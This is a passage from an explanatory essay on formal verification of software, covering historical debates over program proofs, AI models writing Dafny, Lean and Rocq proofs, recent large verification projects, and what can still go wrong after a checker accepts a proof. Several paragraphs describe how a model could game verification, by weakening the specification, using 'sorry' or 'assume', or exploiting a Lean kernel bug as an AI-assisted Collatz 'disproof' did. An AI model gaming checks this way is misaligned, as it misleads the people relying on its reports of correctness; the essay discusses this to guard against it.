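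They argued that nothing like this could happen to a program proof, because it is long, shallow and dull, and nobody would read it. People could only believe it blindly or not at all. They also rejected the reply that people could verify big systems piece by piece. Changing one line can wreck a program, so they saw no reason to think a proof would still hold after even a small change, or that many small proofs would add up to a large one.

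Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of proving programs correct, had already answered an earlier version of the paper, which the three presented at a conference in 1977. In *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, he replied that everyone knew of cases where a proof had greatly increased confidence in a program. He accused the critics of making program proofs unfit for discussion simply by calling them ugly, and he was especially scornful of their suggestion that a line of program needs 66 lines of proof. The seL4 proof later needed 23 lines per line of program, which is much closer to the critics' figure than to the short, elegant proofs Dijkstra had in mind.

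Leslie Lamport and W. D. Maurer defended verification in their 1979 letters. Lamport wrote that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that no vote can change this. Maurer answered the article point by point. He argued that a program with n subroutines can be verified with n + 1 proofs, one for each subroutine and one for the main program, and that after a change the proofs of the untouched subroutines still hold. He added that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, yet people trust compilers.

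In their response, De Millo and colleagues accused both of confusing algorithms with programs. Maurer had enjoyed puzzling over why an 11-line sorting program always stops, but they doubted anyone would do the same for a report writer in a company's Cobol accounting system. They also complained, fairly in 1979, that there was no objective evidence that program proving was as effective as ad hoc testing. Lamport later wrote, in a note on *Letter to the Editor*, that the article made excellent observations but set up a false choice between engineering without verification and the most naive kind of verification.

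The later history of mathematics counts against De Millo and colleagues' main argument. Mathematicians accept Gonthier's and Hales's formal proofs, though hardly anyone has read them line by line. They believe the theorems because they have read the statements and trust the proof assistant. De Millo and colleagues were right that trust requires people to examine something together, but what they examine can be the proof assistant's kernel, which is short, interesting to specialists, and the same for every proof. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), de Moura tells Lorica that users can also export Lean proofs to other checkers, two of which are themselves verified programs.

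### The abstract machine and the physical one

The philosopher James Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In *Program Verification*, Fetzer (1988) argued that the subject relies on an ambiguity between algorithms and running programs. An algorithm is a logical structure that people can prove things about, but a running program causes physical events, which people can know about only from experience and never with certainty. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing what programs do was "not even a theoretical possibility".

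Ten computer scientists called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter to the journal (*Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They said nobody in the field promised certainty about hardware, and that researchers had already applied formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Dijkstra had promised something very like that certainty. Hoare had written that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text.

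The logician Jon Barwise made the most useful contribution in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He thought both sides were liable to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it models. Fetzer is right that nobody can prove a correctness theorem about a physical computer. But one can prove a theorem about a model of the computer, and its value depends on how accurate the model is. Engineers routinely rely on mathematics in this way. Barwise judged models of computers to be better than most, since people built the machines and know how they work.

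In his article, Barwise quoted Hoare's sentence without the words "in any given environment", and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to object. The missing words matter because the compiler, the operating system and the hardware are all part of the environment. Barwise replied that even the full sentence is ambiguous, since "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

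Fetzer's argument is sound, but it rules out less than the article suggests. Paulson (2025) observes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that the argument works only against someone who thinks verification lets us abandon testing completely. A test runs on the real machine, so it can reveal a faulty chip or a wrong assumption about the operating system, while a proof covers inputs that nobody will ever test.

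### The model and the world

Smith's objection is more serious in practice. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles. Its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. People at the threat-assessment conference doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and so nobody launched missiles in response.

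Smith distinguishes the program, a model of the part of the world it deals with, and the world itself. The designers write both the program and the specification in terms of the model. A proof shows that the program and specification agree, so it can't reveal that the model omits the moon. The system would presumably have raised the same false alarm even with a proof of correctness. Smith wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", since they prove only that two formal descriptions fit together.

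This can go wrong even in simple arithmetic. Suppose the specification for a factoring program says that, given a number C, it must produce A and B with A × B = C. A program proved to meet that specification can return 1 and 14 when given 14. If the specification is changed to rule out 1 as a factor, the program can still return −1 and −14.

Dijkstra agreed about what a proof covers. *In reply to comments* describes the specification as a "logical firewall" between two problems. The "correctness problem" is how to build something that meets the specification, and the "pleasantness problem" is whether anyone would like the result. Symbol manipulation deals with the first, and psychology and experiment with the second. The disagreement is over how well the specification keeps these problems separate. Smith expected people to keep adjusting the specification and the program until they matched.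 De Millo and colleagues saw the same danger, because a specification altered to suit the program is no longer an independent check on it.

Barwise wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system "is a piece of cake" compared with modelling a program's users and surroundings, and this seems right. Engineers know a lot about how a processor departs from its idealised description. They know far less about what users believe, what they will try to do, and what else might appear in front of the radar.

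### What cheap proofs change

Much of the case against verification was about labour. In 1979 Maurer offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000, and admitted that this was not cost-effective. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years, or about half a working day for each line of C. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to formalise a 166-page mathematics paper that OpenAI produced and formalised in 17 hours. Cook's figure rests on a guess that research papers take 20 times as much work to formalise as textbooks, and it compares human labour with a machine's running time. But the ratio is nearly 8,000 to one, so the machine would still be far faster even if the guess were badly wrong.

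Fast machine-written proofs therefore answer the objection that nobody would have the patience to write one. They also weaken the objection that programs keep changing. If a machine can prove the payroll program correct again each time the rates change, it doesn't matter much that the old proof is useless. Somebody must still update the specification, though, and it still has to cover 3,000 pay rates.

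Fetzer's and Smith's objections still stand, since neither was about how much effort verification takes. The worry about independence may even grow if a language model writes both the specification and the code. When different programmers wrote them, they at least had a chance of making different mistakes. A model that misunderstands the request could write the same mistake into both, then prove that the code meets the specification.

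De Millo and colleagues also warned of a "Titanic effect". People who believe a system can't fail remove its safeguards, so when it does fail, it fails badly. Their example came from the notes on Euclid, a language meant for verified programs. Its designers made no special provision for run-time errors, because verified programs should not have any. This danger grows as proofs become common, especially if people take a proof as a reason to drop tests and monitoring.

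Machine-generated proofs can be entirely correct and still lack the insight that people gain by finding a proof themselves, as the mathematician Terence Tao remarks in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users. A company may not care about this loss while its software works, but it will when requirements change and none of its engineers can explain why the code is the way it is.

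### Proofs in place of reviewers

Kleppmann, who expects AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Kleppmann thinks proofs suit language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. People would no longer look at the code, just as they don't look at a compiler's output. Kleppmann admits that the difficulty then moves to the specification, but says that writing one is far easier than writing a proof by hand. That is true, but if machines write the proofs, the work of writing and checking a specification should be compared with the work of reviewing the code. For the French payroll, the specification might not be easier.

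The comparison with compilers, which Maurer had made 46 years earlier, has a similar limit. Programmers can ignore machine code because they have read, or at least written, the source. A specification that replaces the source has to contain everything that people care about. Otherwise, as Maurer noted, a verified program can behave like a union member who "works to rule", following every instruction and still causing trouble. It might, for instance, send a cheque for $0.00 because the specification doesn't forbid it.

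De Moura makes a similar proposal with more emphasis on security. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed through two years of code review. An AI-written encryption library might pass every test and still leak its keys through tiny differences in timing, which a proof of constant running time would rule out. De Moura also argues that a model can learn to fool any fixed set of tests, whereas "a proof cannot be gamed". But a model can still game the specification. The factoring program that answers 1 and 14 has a valid proof, and so would a compressor that does nothing. De Moura calls testing complementary to proof.

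In Miranda's account of Fermat's Last Theorem, people check the short statement and Lean checks the long proof. Miranda is more cautious about the human part, warning that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, and that people who only skim what a model produces will skim specifications too. They don't need to follow every line of the proof, but they have to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. This division of labour is sensible for a sorting function or a compression library, but it offers much less for a system whose specification is itself long.

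In *Human skepticism and formal verification*, Benjamin Friedman (2026), a mathematician in Montreal, objects to the idea that the results in the 722 papers OpenAI released in October were settled on the day they came out. Friedman believes results that Lean has checked, but regards this as "basically an appeal to authority". In Friedman's view, a proof is a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who gives in only when compelled. Lean mechanises the sceptic's role, which is valuable, but people who read its output have not been compelled by the argument. They don't know that the result is true until they have studied it and convinced themselves.

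For mathematics this is a reasonable standard, since understanding is much of the point. Friedman notes that it is far too strict for most of life, and it is too strict for code review because no team can study all the code that its models write. The team has to trust a person or a tool for most of it. If Lean has checked a proof about the code, a doubter can run the proof through a different checker and read the specification. A learned critic's complaint about a particular line can also be checked. But when the critic approves a change without comment, a doubter can examine only the code and the critic's past record.

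## How much generated code can now be proved correct, and at what cost?

For most of the history of formal verification, proving a real program correct took far more work than writing it. The seL4 microkernel took about two person-years to design and write, and its proof took 20. Nearly half of that time went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, but the rest was still about five times the effort spent on the kernel. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs for CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, are eight times as long as the compiler, while those for seL4 are 23 times as long as the kernel. Verification was therefore worth the effort only for small programs whose failure would be very expensive.

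Automatic verifiers such as Dafny take less work to use, but programmers still have to supply annotations when the solver gets stuck, and most of them have never studied the logic this requires. One proposed remedy is dafny-annotator, in which a language model suggests the missing annotations and a search procedure tries them out. Models have since progressed to writing whole programs with their proofs.

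### The loop between model and verifier

In the basic method, the model writes a program and a proof. The verifier either accepts them or reports what it could not prove, in which case the model tries again.

Suppose the task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the postcondition is that the result s equals n(n + 1)/2. The model writes a program that starts with i = 0 and s = 0 and, while i < n, adds 1 to i and then adds i to s. The program is correct, but Dafny rejects it. After a loop ends, Dafny can use only the stated invariants and the fact that the loop condition is false to reason about the variables the loop changed.

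On its second attempt the model adds the invariant s = i(i + 1)/2. This is true at the start, when both sides are 0, and each pass preserves it, because i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. Dafny still rejects the program. When the loop ends, i is at least n, but the invariant doesn't rule out a larger value. On the third attempt the model adds the invariant i ≤ n. Now i must equal n at the end, so s = n(n + 1)/2, and Dafny accepts the program.

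Retrying works well here because a sound verifier never accepts a wrong program, however many the model submits. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, then the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts. (Real attempts aren't independent. The model learns from the error messages, which helps, but some problems are beyond it however often it tries.)

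The same loop is riskier with a learned critic. Suppose the critic accepts every correct program and also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The first program it accepts is then correct with probability

*p / (p + (1 − p) f)*

With p = 10% and f = 5%, 69% of accepted programs are correct. On a harder task, where p = 1%, only 17% are, even though the critic still rejects 95% of wrong programs. With a verifier, f is zero, so a harder task takes more attempts but the accepted programs are just as trustworthy.

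All this assumes that the model can't change the specification. Dafny has an "assume" statement that tells the verifier to accept a claim without proof, and Lean has "sorry". A model that may use them, or may weaken the postcondition, can get anything accepted. Whoever runs the loop has to lock the specification beforehand and reject proofs that use such shortcuts.

The verifier's verdicts can also be used to train the model. Models have far less Dafny or Lean code to learn from than Python, and Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), gives this as one reason why verification is hard for them. A verifier makes up for some of this shortage because it can check as many new attempts as the model can produce. The thesis uses the verifier to reward open models during training, beginning with Dafny, and to guide the search when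 a trained model works on a problem.

In a common version of this training, the model makes several attempts at one problem, and the trainer scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. If the verifier accepts two of eight attempts, the average reward is 0.25. The two successes score +0.75 and become more likely, and the six failures score −0.25 and become less likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Rewards from a verifier are therefore most useful on problems the model already solves occasionally, and a trainer has to break harder ones into smaller steps.

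### What the benchmarks measured

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues measured how often models succeed at "vericoding", which means writing a program from a formal specification together with a proof that the verifier accepts. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages, and they tested commercial and open models on it without special training.

| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
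|---|---|---|
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |

Much of the gap presumably arises because the solvers in Dafny and Verus handle many proof steps that the model has to write out in Lean. But the three sets of problems also differ, so the figures don't show exactly how much harder Lean is. Adding an English description made little difference, which makes sense if the specification already contains everything the program has to satisfy.

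The benchmark also shows that models were improving quickly. On an easier Dafny task, where the model only adds annotations to a finished program, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. The 2025 figures are therefore a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026. They also concern small, self-contained problems with specifications already written.

A verified compiler is a better test of whether models can write proofs that used to take experts months. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou had Claude Opus 4.6 prove the correctness of one stage of CertiRocq, a verified compiler for Rocq's own language. This stage names every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y = g(x), then f(y)". The theorem states that the rewritten program behaves like the original. Paraskevopoulou guided the work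 but wrote none of the proof code.

Experts had earlier spent several months proving a closely related stage correct, and Claude had their proof as a template. The experiment therefore shows that a model can adapt an expert's method to a new case, but not that it would have found the method itself. Adapting proofs is still very useful in practice, since a large verification project contains many similar ones.

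### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The largest project so far starts from existing tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source libraries. Each library has one or more entry points, short programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to the library.

A fuzz-test entry point is nearly a specification already, because one can try to prove that no input causes a crash instead of testing only some inputs. In October 2026 Anthropic and the start-up Theorem did this for 123 libraries, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced. The proofs cover 239 entry points and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each theorem states that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash,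 a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could only ever try a negligible fraction of them.

Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. The proofs total about 180 million lines, including some 600,000 for one binary of 18,000 instructions, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian open-source news site OpenNET. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a higher figure of a billion lines. The lower figure fits better with the length of a single proof, since 239 proofs of 600,000 lines make about 143 million.

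Failed proofs turned out to be a good way to find bugs. Suppose a library writes to position i of a buffer. To prove the write safe, Claude must show that i is less than the buffer's length. If some input makes i too large, no proof exists, and the condition Claude can't prove points to the faulty line and the kind of input that triggers the bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and others were logic errors.

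The team also reportedly planted seven bugs, and random testing missed five of them. If a bug appears only when four particular bytes have one exact value, for example, a purely random input triggers it about once in four billion tries. Modern fuzzers do better because they keep and alter inputs that reach new parts of the program, but they aren't guaranteed to find the bug. Seven bugs are too few to estimate a miss rate, and the result depends on which bugs the team chose to plant.

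### What the theorems leave out

The project's theorems rule out the kind of fault fuzzers look for, which includes many of the worst security holes in C programs. A library can satisfy one of these theorems and still give wrong answers, just as the sorting function that always returns the empty list would pass any amount of fuzzing.

Two smaller parts of the project went further. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format agrees with RFC 1950, the public document that defines the format. It also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, in Rust, and proved with Verus that it follows a formal specification of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves. The proof couldn't show that the specification matched the Python people use, so the team also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed for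 99.95% of them, and the remaining 850 or so were known oddities.

The computer in the theorems is also simpler than most people's. It has a RISC-V processor, whose instruction set is small and regular, and runs one thread with a fixed amount of memory. Each program is a single file that contains its own copy of the C library. The proofs don't cover programs that load shared libraries while running, or hardware faults.

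The restriction to one thread makes verification much simpler. When two threads run ten instructions each, the processor can interleave them in 184,756 orders. A proof about multiple threads can't cover these orders one at a time, so it needs extra invariants for the data the threads share.

Claude changed some of the libraries to remove bugs, and the proofs for those libraries cover the repaired code. Users benefit only after the maintainers accept the repairs and publish a new version. Claude also could not prove some entry points safe. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is releasing the specifications for these, along with the proofs for libraries that needed no changes, and has invited others to check them.

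### What one library costs

cJSON is a small C library for JSON, a common text format for data. Its proof reportedly runs to some 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C. That is about 1,600 lines of proof for each line of C, or 70 times the ratio for seL4, even though seL4's proof establishes much more.

Very little of the proofs is about JSON, however, because the theorem covers the whole compiled program, including its startup code and the C library functions that allocate memory and copy strings. Even at a generous guess of about ten instructions per line of C, 391 lines would compile to fewer than 4,000 instructions, while the binaries in this project have about 18,000. The proofs have about 33 lines per instruction, which looks less excessive than the ratio per line of C.

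Most of the other instructions recur in every binary. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) notes that the Anthropic and Theorem binaries all use musl, a compact version of the C library. Once someone has proved that musl's copying function copies the right number of bytes and alters nothing else, the proof for any program that calls it can use that lemma, provided it holds wherever the function sits in memory. The description of the processor and the rules for reasoning about it are also reusable, like the tools that took nearly half of the effort on seL4.

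Zhang and colleagues paid about $25,000, not counting salaries, to formalise the Poincaré conjecture in 2.8 million lines of Lean. At that rate, the cJSON proof would cost about $5,600, or $14 for each line of C, and all 180 million lines would cost $1.6 million. These are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. Zhang and colleagues used subscriptions, which can be much cheaper than list prices for the same use, so the true cost of generating every line could be several times higher. But copying a finished lemma from one proof to another costs almost nothing.

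At $150,000 per person-year, the 20 person-years spent on the seL4 proof would come to $3 million, or about $345 per line of seL4. Even if the cJSON estimate is ten times too low, proving that a library can't crash now costs less per line than the seL4 proof did. Proving that a library gives the right answers would cost more, and how much more depends mainly on how complicated its specification is.

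### Ordinary processors and stronger guarantees

Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, instead of musl. Leip explains why this makes proofs harder. On x86, glibc executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V before a simple program reaches its first line. It also chooses among several versions of its functions to suit the processor. The version of the string comparison function it picked on the test machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps in musl on RISC-V.

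The security company Zellic and its partner V12 began work in mid-September 2026, and by the end of October they had a Lean proof that follows a glibc program on x86 from start to finish, which they believe is the first published. The proof covers a single thread and assumes one specific processor and a kernel that never refuses a request for memory. The theorem allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, but once the program's own code begins, every run must end as the theorem specifies. The result is narrower than Anthropic's 239 theorems, but it removes one reason to think that such proofs would work only on an easy processor.

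Google DeepMind has proved something much stronger about a single program, libsignal, which the Signal messaging app uses to encrypt conversations. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) examines the code as compiled for ARM processors and proves theorems about what an attacker can learn. The proved properties include forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals a user's current keys still can't read older messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after such a theft.

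In AlphaProof Code, a person works with one agent to write the specification. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the specification the person approved. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor description. Those 26,000 lines have to be right, and no proof covers them. At 200 lines an hour, a person would need 130 hours to read them, about a 250th of the time needed to read the proofs as well.

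EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the verified binary was a small command-line program built around libsignal. The proofs cover conversations between two people but not key generation. The main results concern attackers with ordinary computers. For attackers with a future quantum computer, the only proof is that the opening handshake stays secret, and it assumes the encryption is unbreakable. The work took four weeks.

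The team also checked that their theorems weren't too weak to rule out bugs. They put two old bugs back into test versions of the program and obtained machine-checked proofs that each version violates a security theorem. This is a sensible precaution that takes little effort and helps guard against specifications that a useless program would satisfy, but it covers only the bugs that someone thought to put back.

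### Code without a specification

Both projects could start from a precise crash condition or a published protocol. Python has a reference manual, but in odd cases the only authority on what a program should do is CPython's behavior. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line and prove theorems about the copies.

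One of these functions counts the numbers in a range. When the step is positive and the range isn't empty, the answer is 1 + (hi − 1 − lo)/step, rounded down. The range from 0 up to but not including 10, in steps of 3, has 1 + 9/3 = 4 members: 0, 3, 6 and 9. But if lo is the smallest signed 64-bit integer and hi the largest, the difference doesn't fit in a signed 64-bit integer. The C code avoids this by converting the numbers to unsigned integers, which wrap around at 2^64, and the Lean copy has to reproduce the wrapping exactly. A copy that used mathematical integers would be easier to reason about, but a proof about it could miss an overflow in the real code.

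The theorems are about the copy, so they apply to the original code only as far as the copy is faithful. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before attempting any proofs. A second agent, which had not written the copy, then had to approve the work. Andrews and Zhang thus used a learned critic for the one check Lean could not do, since Lean can't compare a Lean function with C code that it has no description of. By 9 November, 4,071 functions had passed, or 16% of CPython. Coverage was lowest in the interpreter's core, at 10%, and in the standard library, at 9%.

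The project has led to 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory. That is a remarkable number for CPython, one of the most heavily used programs in the world. It is also a good argument for attempting proofs even when nobody has a specification, because proving anything about a function requires saying what it does in every case, including cases its programmers never considered.

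People wrote nearly all of the code in these projects, mostly before language models were useful for programming. Generated code should be easier to prove correct in one respect, because an agent that writes its own program can choose a structure that makes the proof simple, as Claude could with its Python interpreter in Rust and its zlib in Lean. An agent proving an old C library safe has to work with the existing code. But old libraries come with decades of documents, tests and users who would complain about a wrong answer, while a newly generated program may have only the request that prompted it. The share of generated code that comes with any proof is almost certainly tiny, and the price of proofs is less and less of the reason.

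### When the code changes

Proofs need maintenance after the verifier accepts them, because programmers will change the code. Proofs about untouched subroutines usually survive, as Maurer expected, but some small changes break many proofs. The seL4 team once added a feature that let a program answer a message more efficiently. It affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on, and repairing the proofs took about a person-year.

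How much proof work a change requires depends on the kind of change. A project like Signal's has one set of proofs that the protocol is secure and another that the code follows the protocol. If somebody rewrites a function to make it faster, only the second set needs work, but a change to the protocol can break both.

When a code change shouldn't affect the results, the old version can serve as the specification. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how Aristotle, an agent from the company Harmonic, proved that a faster version of a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers is equivalent to the original. Anything already proved about the original's results then holds for the faster version, and nobody has to write a new specification. A large share of everyday programming consists of changes like this, such as speeding up a slow function or tidying a confusing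 one, so this may turn out to be one of the most practical uses of automated proofs.

A proof about a compiled program can fail even when no programmer has changed the source code, because a new version of the compiler may turn the same code into different instructions. The team can then keep shipping the old binary or run the agents again. Rechecking proofs also takes computing power. Buzzard needed 96 cores to compile the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, and the proofs for the 123 libraries are about 14 times as long. A company that changes its code a hundred times a day could realistically recheck only the lemmas that each change affects.

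Maintainers also need a model that can repair the proofs for as long as they want to keep them, because nobody is going to edit 630,000 lines of machine-written Rocq by hand. This could be a problem for volunteers who maintain an open-source library if the only capable models are expensive or belong to a company that may withdraw them.

When the agents fail to repair a proof, the new code might contain a bug, or it might be correct and the agents haven't found the proof yet. Blocking every such change would make proofs unpopular with programmers who have a deadline. A team working on an encryption library would be wiser to wait for the proof, but other teams could accept the change based on tests and a critic's review while the agents keep working, as long as they stop describing the program as verified in the meantime.

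## What can still be wrong after a machine accepts the proof?

When a proof assistant accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, as long as the checker works. Whether the program does what its users want depends on the rest of the trusted base. The statement may differ from what people had in mind, or rest on a wrong definition. The kernel may have a bug, and so may the compiler and runtime that turn proved code into a running program. Most programs also contain code that nobody has proved anything about. People have found faults in each of these places, and language models made them much easier to find in 2026.

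### Statements

In November 2026 Buzzard published a list of questions to ask before believing a theorem because Lean has checked it. One is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Buzzard's blog, Xena, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

*For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.*

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed.

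Anyone who tried to prove the statement would run into this mistake, since no valid proof exists. The opposite mistake, adding a condition that doesn't belong, is more dangerous. Suppose the author required a > 0 but also typed a < 1 by accident. No natural number meets both conditions, so there are no cases in which the statement could fail, and Lean would accept a proof of a line or two.

The papers OpenAI released in October show how much a formal statement can differ from the paper it accompanies. Buzzard counts about 290 results with Lean code, and for around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company released the papers before some of the formalisations were complete. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem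 in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. That is still an achievement, but a reader who sees a Lean file next to the paper could easily assume that Lean had checked the conjecture.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports the results of applying Buzzard's questions to a small website's 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files prove. All the exaggeration was in the English, which kernels don't check, though this is only one site's audit of itself.

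### Definitions

A short statement can depend on many definitions. Human experts have checked the ones in Mathlib, but Mathlib doesn't cover everything yet. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code.

Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups takes five lines, but the file containing it imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

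Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents proved it. If a definition described the wrong group in place of one of the 26 sporadic groups, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and the agents could not have proved it. But this reasoning only covers mistakes that leave a group out. A definition loose enough to also admit groups that don't belong would make it easier to prove that every finite simple group is on the list.

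The same goes for the specification behind the proofs about Signal's encryption library. The agents' success is evidence only against errors that would have made the theorems false.

### The written proof and the formal one

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid flows. For decades nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning stop being smooth after a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can, with a long paper and a Lean formalisation. Mathematicians in this area already took Lean seriously. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster had made three related results public and held back a fourth because its Lean verification was unfinished, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science.

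*Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier--Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) describes OpenAI's formal theorem as a result about "forced" breakdown, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The official prize problem allows such a force, but someone who read only the headlines might think the theorem proves breakdown without one. OpenAI's companion theorem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, needs no force.

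Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that Lean's acceptance of a theorem does not show that a paper's argument for it is right. They distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. In the easier one, the formal statement is already given, and the AI succeeds if Lean accepts any proof of it. In the harder one, which is the only one that tests the written proof, the AI has to translate every definition, statement and argument in a text without changing its meaning.

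They show the difference with a small example, the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x ≥ −1. A user gave ChatGPT a "proof" that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. That factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 while p(0) = 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean checked ChatGPT's proof, so the theorem is true, but the user's argument is still wrong.

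They also found two mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one, the paper has a lemma about undoing a differential operator N on a function F of two variables. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the result using m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5.

The paper's version comes from splitting F into waves and counting powers of the frequency k. Taking m derivatives multiplies a wave by up to |k|^m, and undoing N multiplies it by at most one more power of |k|. Since F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink like (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). The product shrinks like (1 + |k|)^−3, so the sum over all two-dimensional frequencies is finite. This calculation is correct, given the paper's earlier bound on N. The Lean proof uses a cruder argument that requires an extra derivative. The weaker lemma was still enough for the final theorem because F has infinitely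 many derivatives.

The other mismatch is in a bound on a pressure term, where the Lean code proves a different inequality from the paper's by a different method. The paper cites a known theorem about certain operators, while the Lean proof uses only a more elementary fact about them.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They want the paper to go through the same peer review as any other. This is reasonable, because although OpenAI has proved the formal theorem, the written text doesn't match the formal proof everywhere.

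They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Like Rice's theorem, this limits methods that must work on every possible input. It is still possible to compare one paper with one Lean file, as they did.

For programs, it usually matters little whether the machine's argument resembles the programmer's, because users only want the program to work. Problems arise when people rely on the accompanying text. A mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative bound is relying on something Lean never checked. So is a programmer who relies on a sentence in a function's documentation when the proof covers only the function's postcondition.

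### The checker

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with the help of AI. It contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted it. But the disproof was invalid. It exploited a bug in the kernel, as de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

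Lean users define a data type by listing the ways to build its values. For example, a tree could be a node that holds a list of smaller trees. This definition nests "tree" inside another type, "list", and the kernel first rewrites such definitions to remove the nesting. If the outer type had a parameter that its values never used, the rewriting dropped that parameter before the kernel had checked it. Someone could hide a meaningless expression there and use it to derive "False", a statement that should have no proof. Every statement follows from False, so the same trick would also have "proved" the conjecture.

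Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The Lean team had a fix within an hour. Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the bug, because Lean checks the hidden expression before it reaches the kernel. An attacker had to write a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel. But The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the exploit worked even with comparator, a tool for checking untrusted proofs.

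Nanoda did check the hidden expression that the kernel missed, but the old version wrongly accepted it because of an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week earlier. Kumar believes it was a coincidence that the expression triggered both bugs, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

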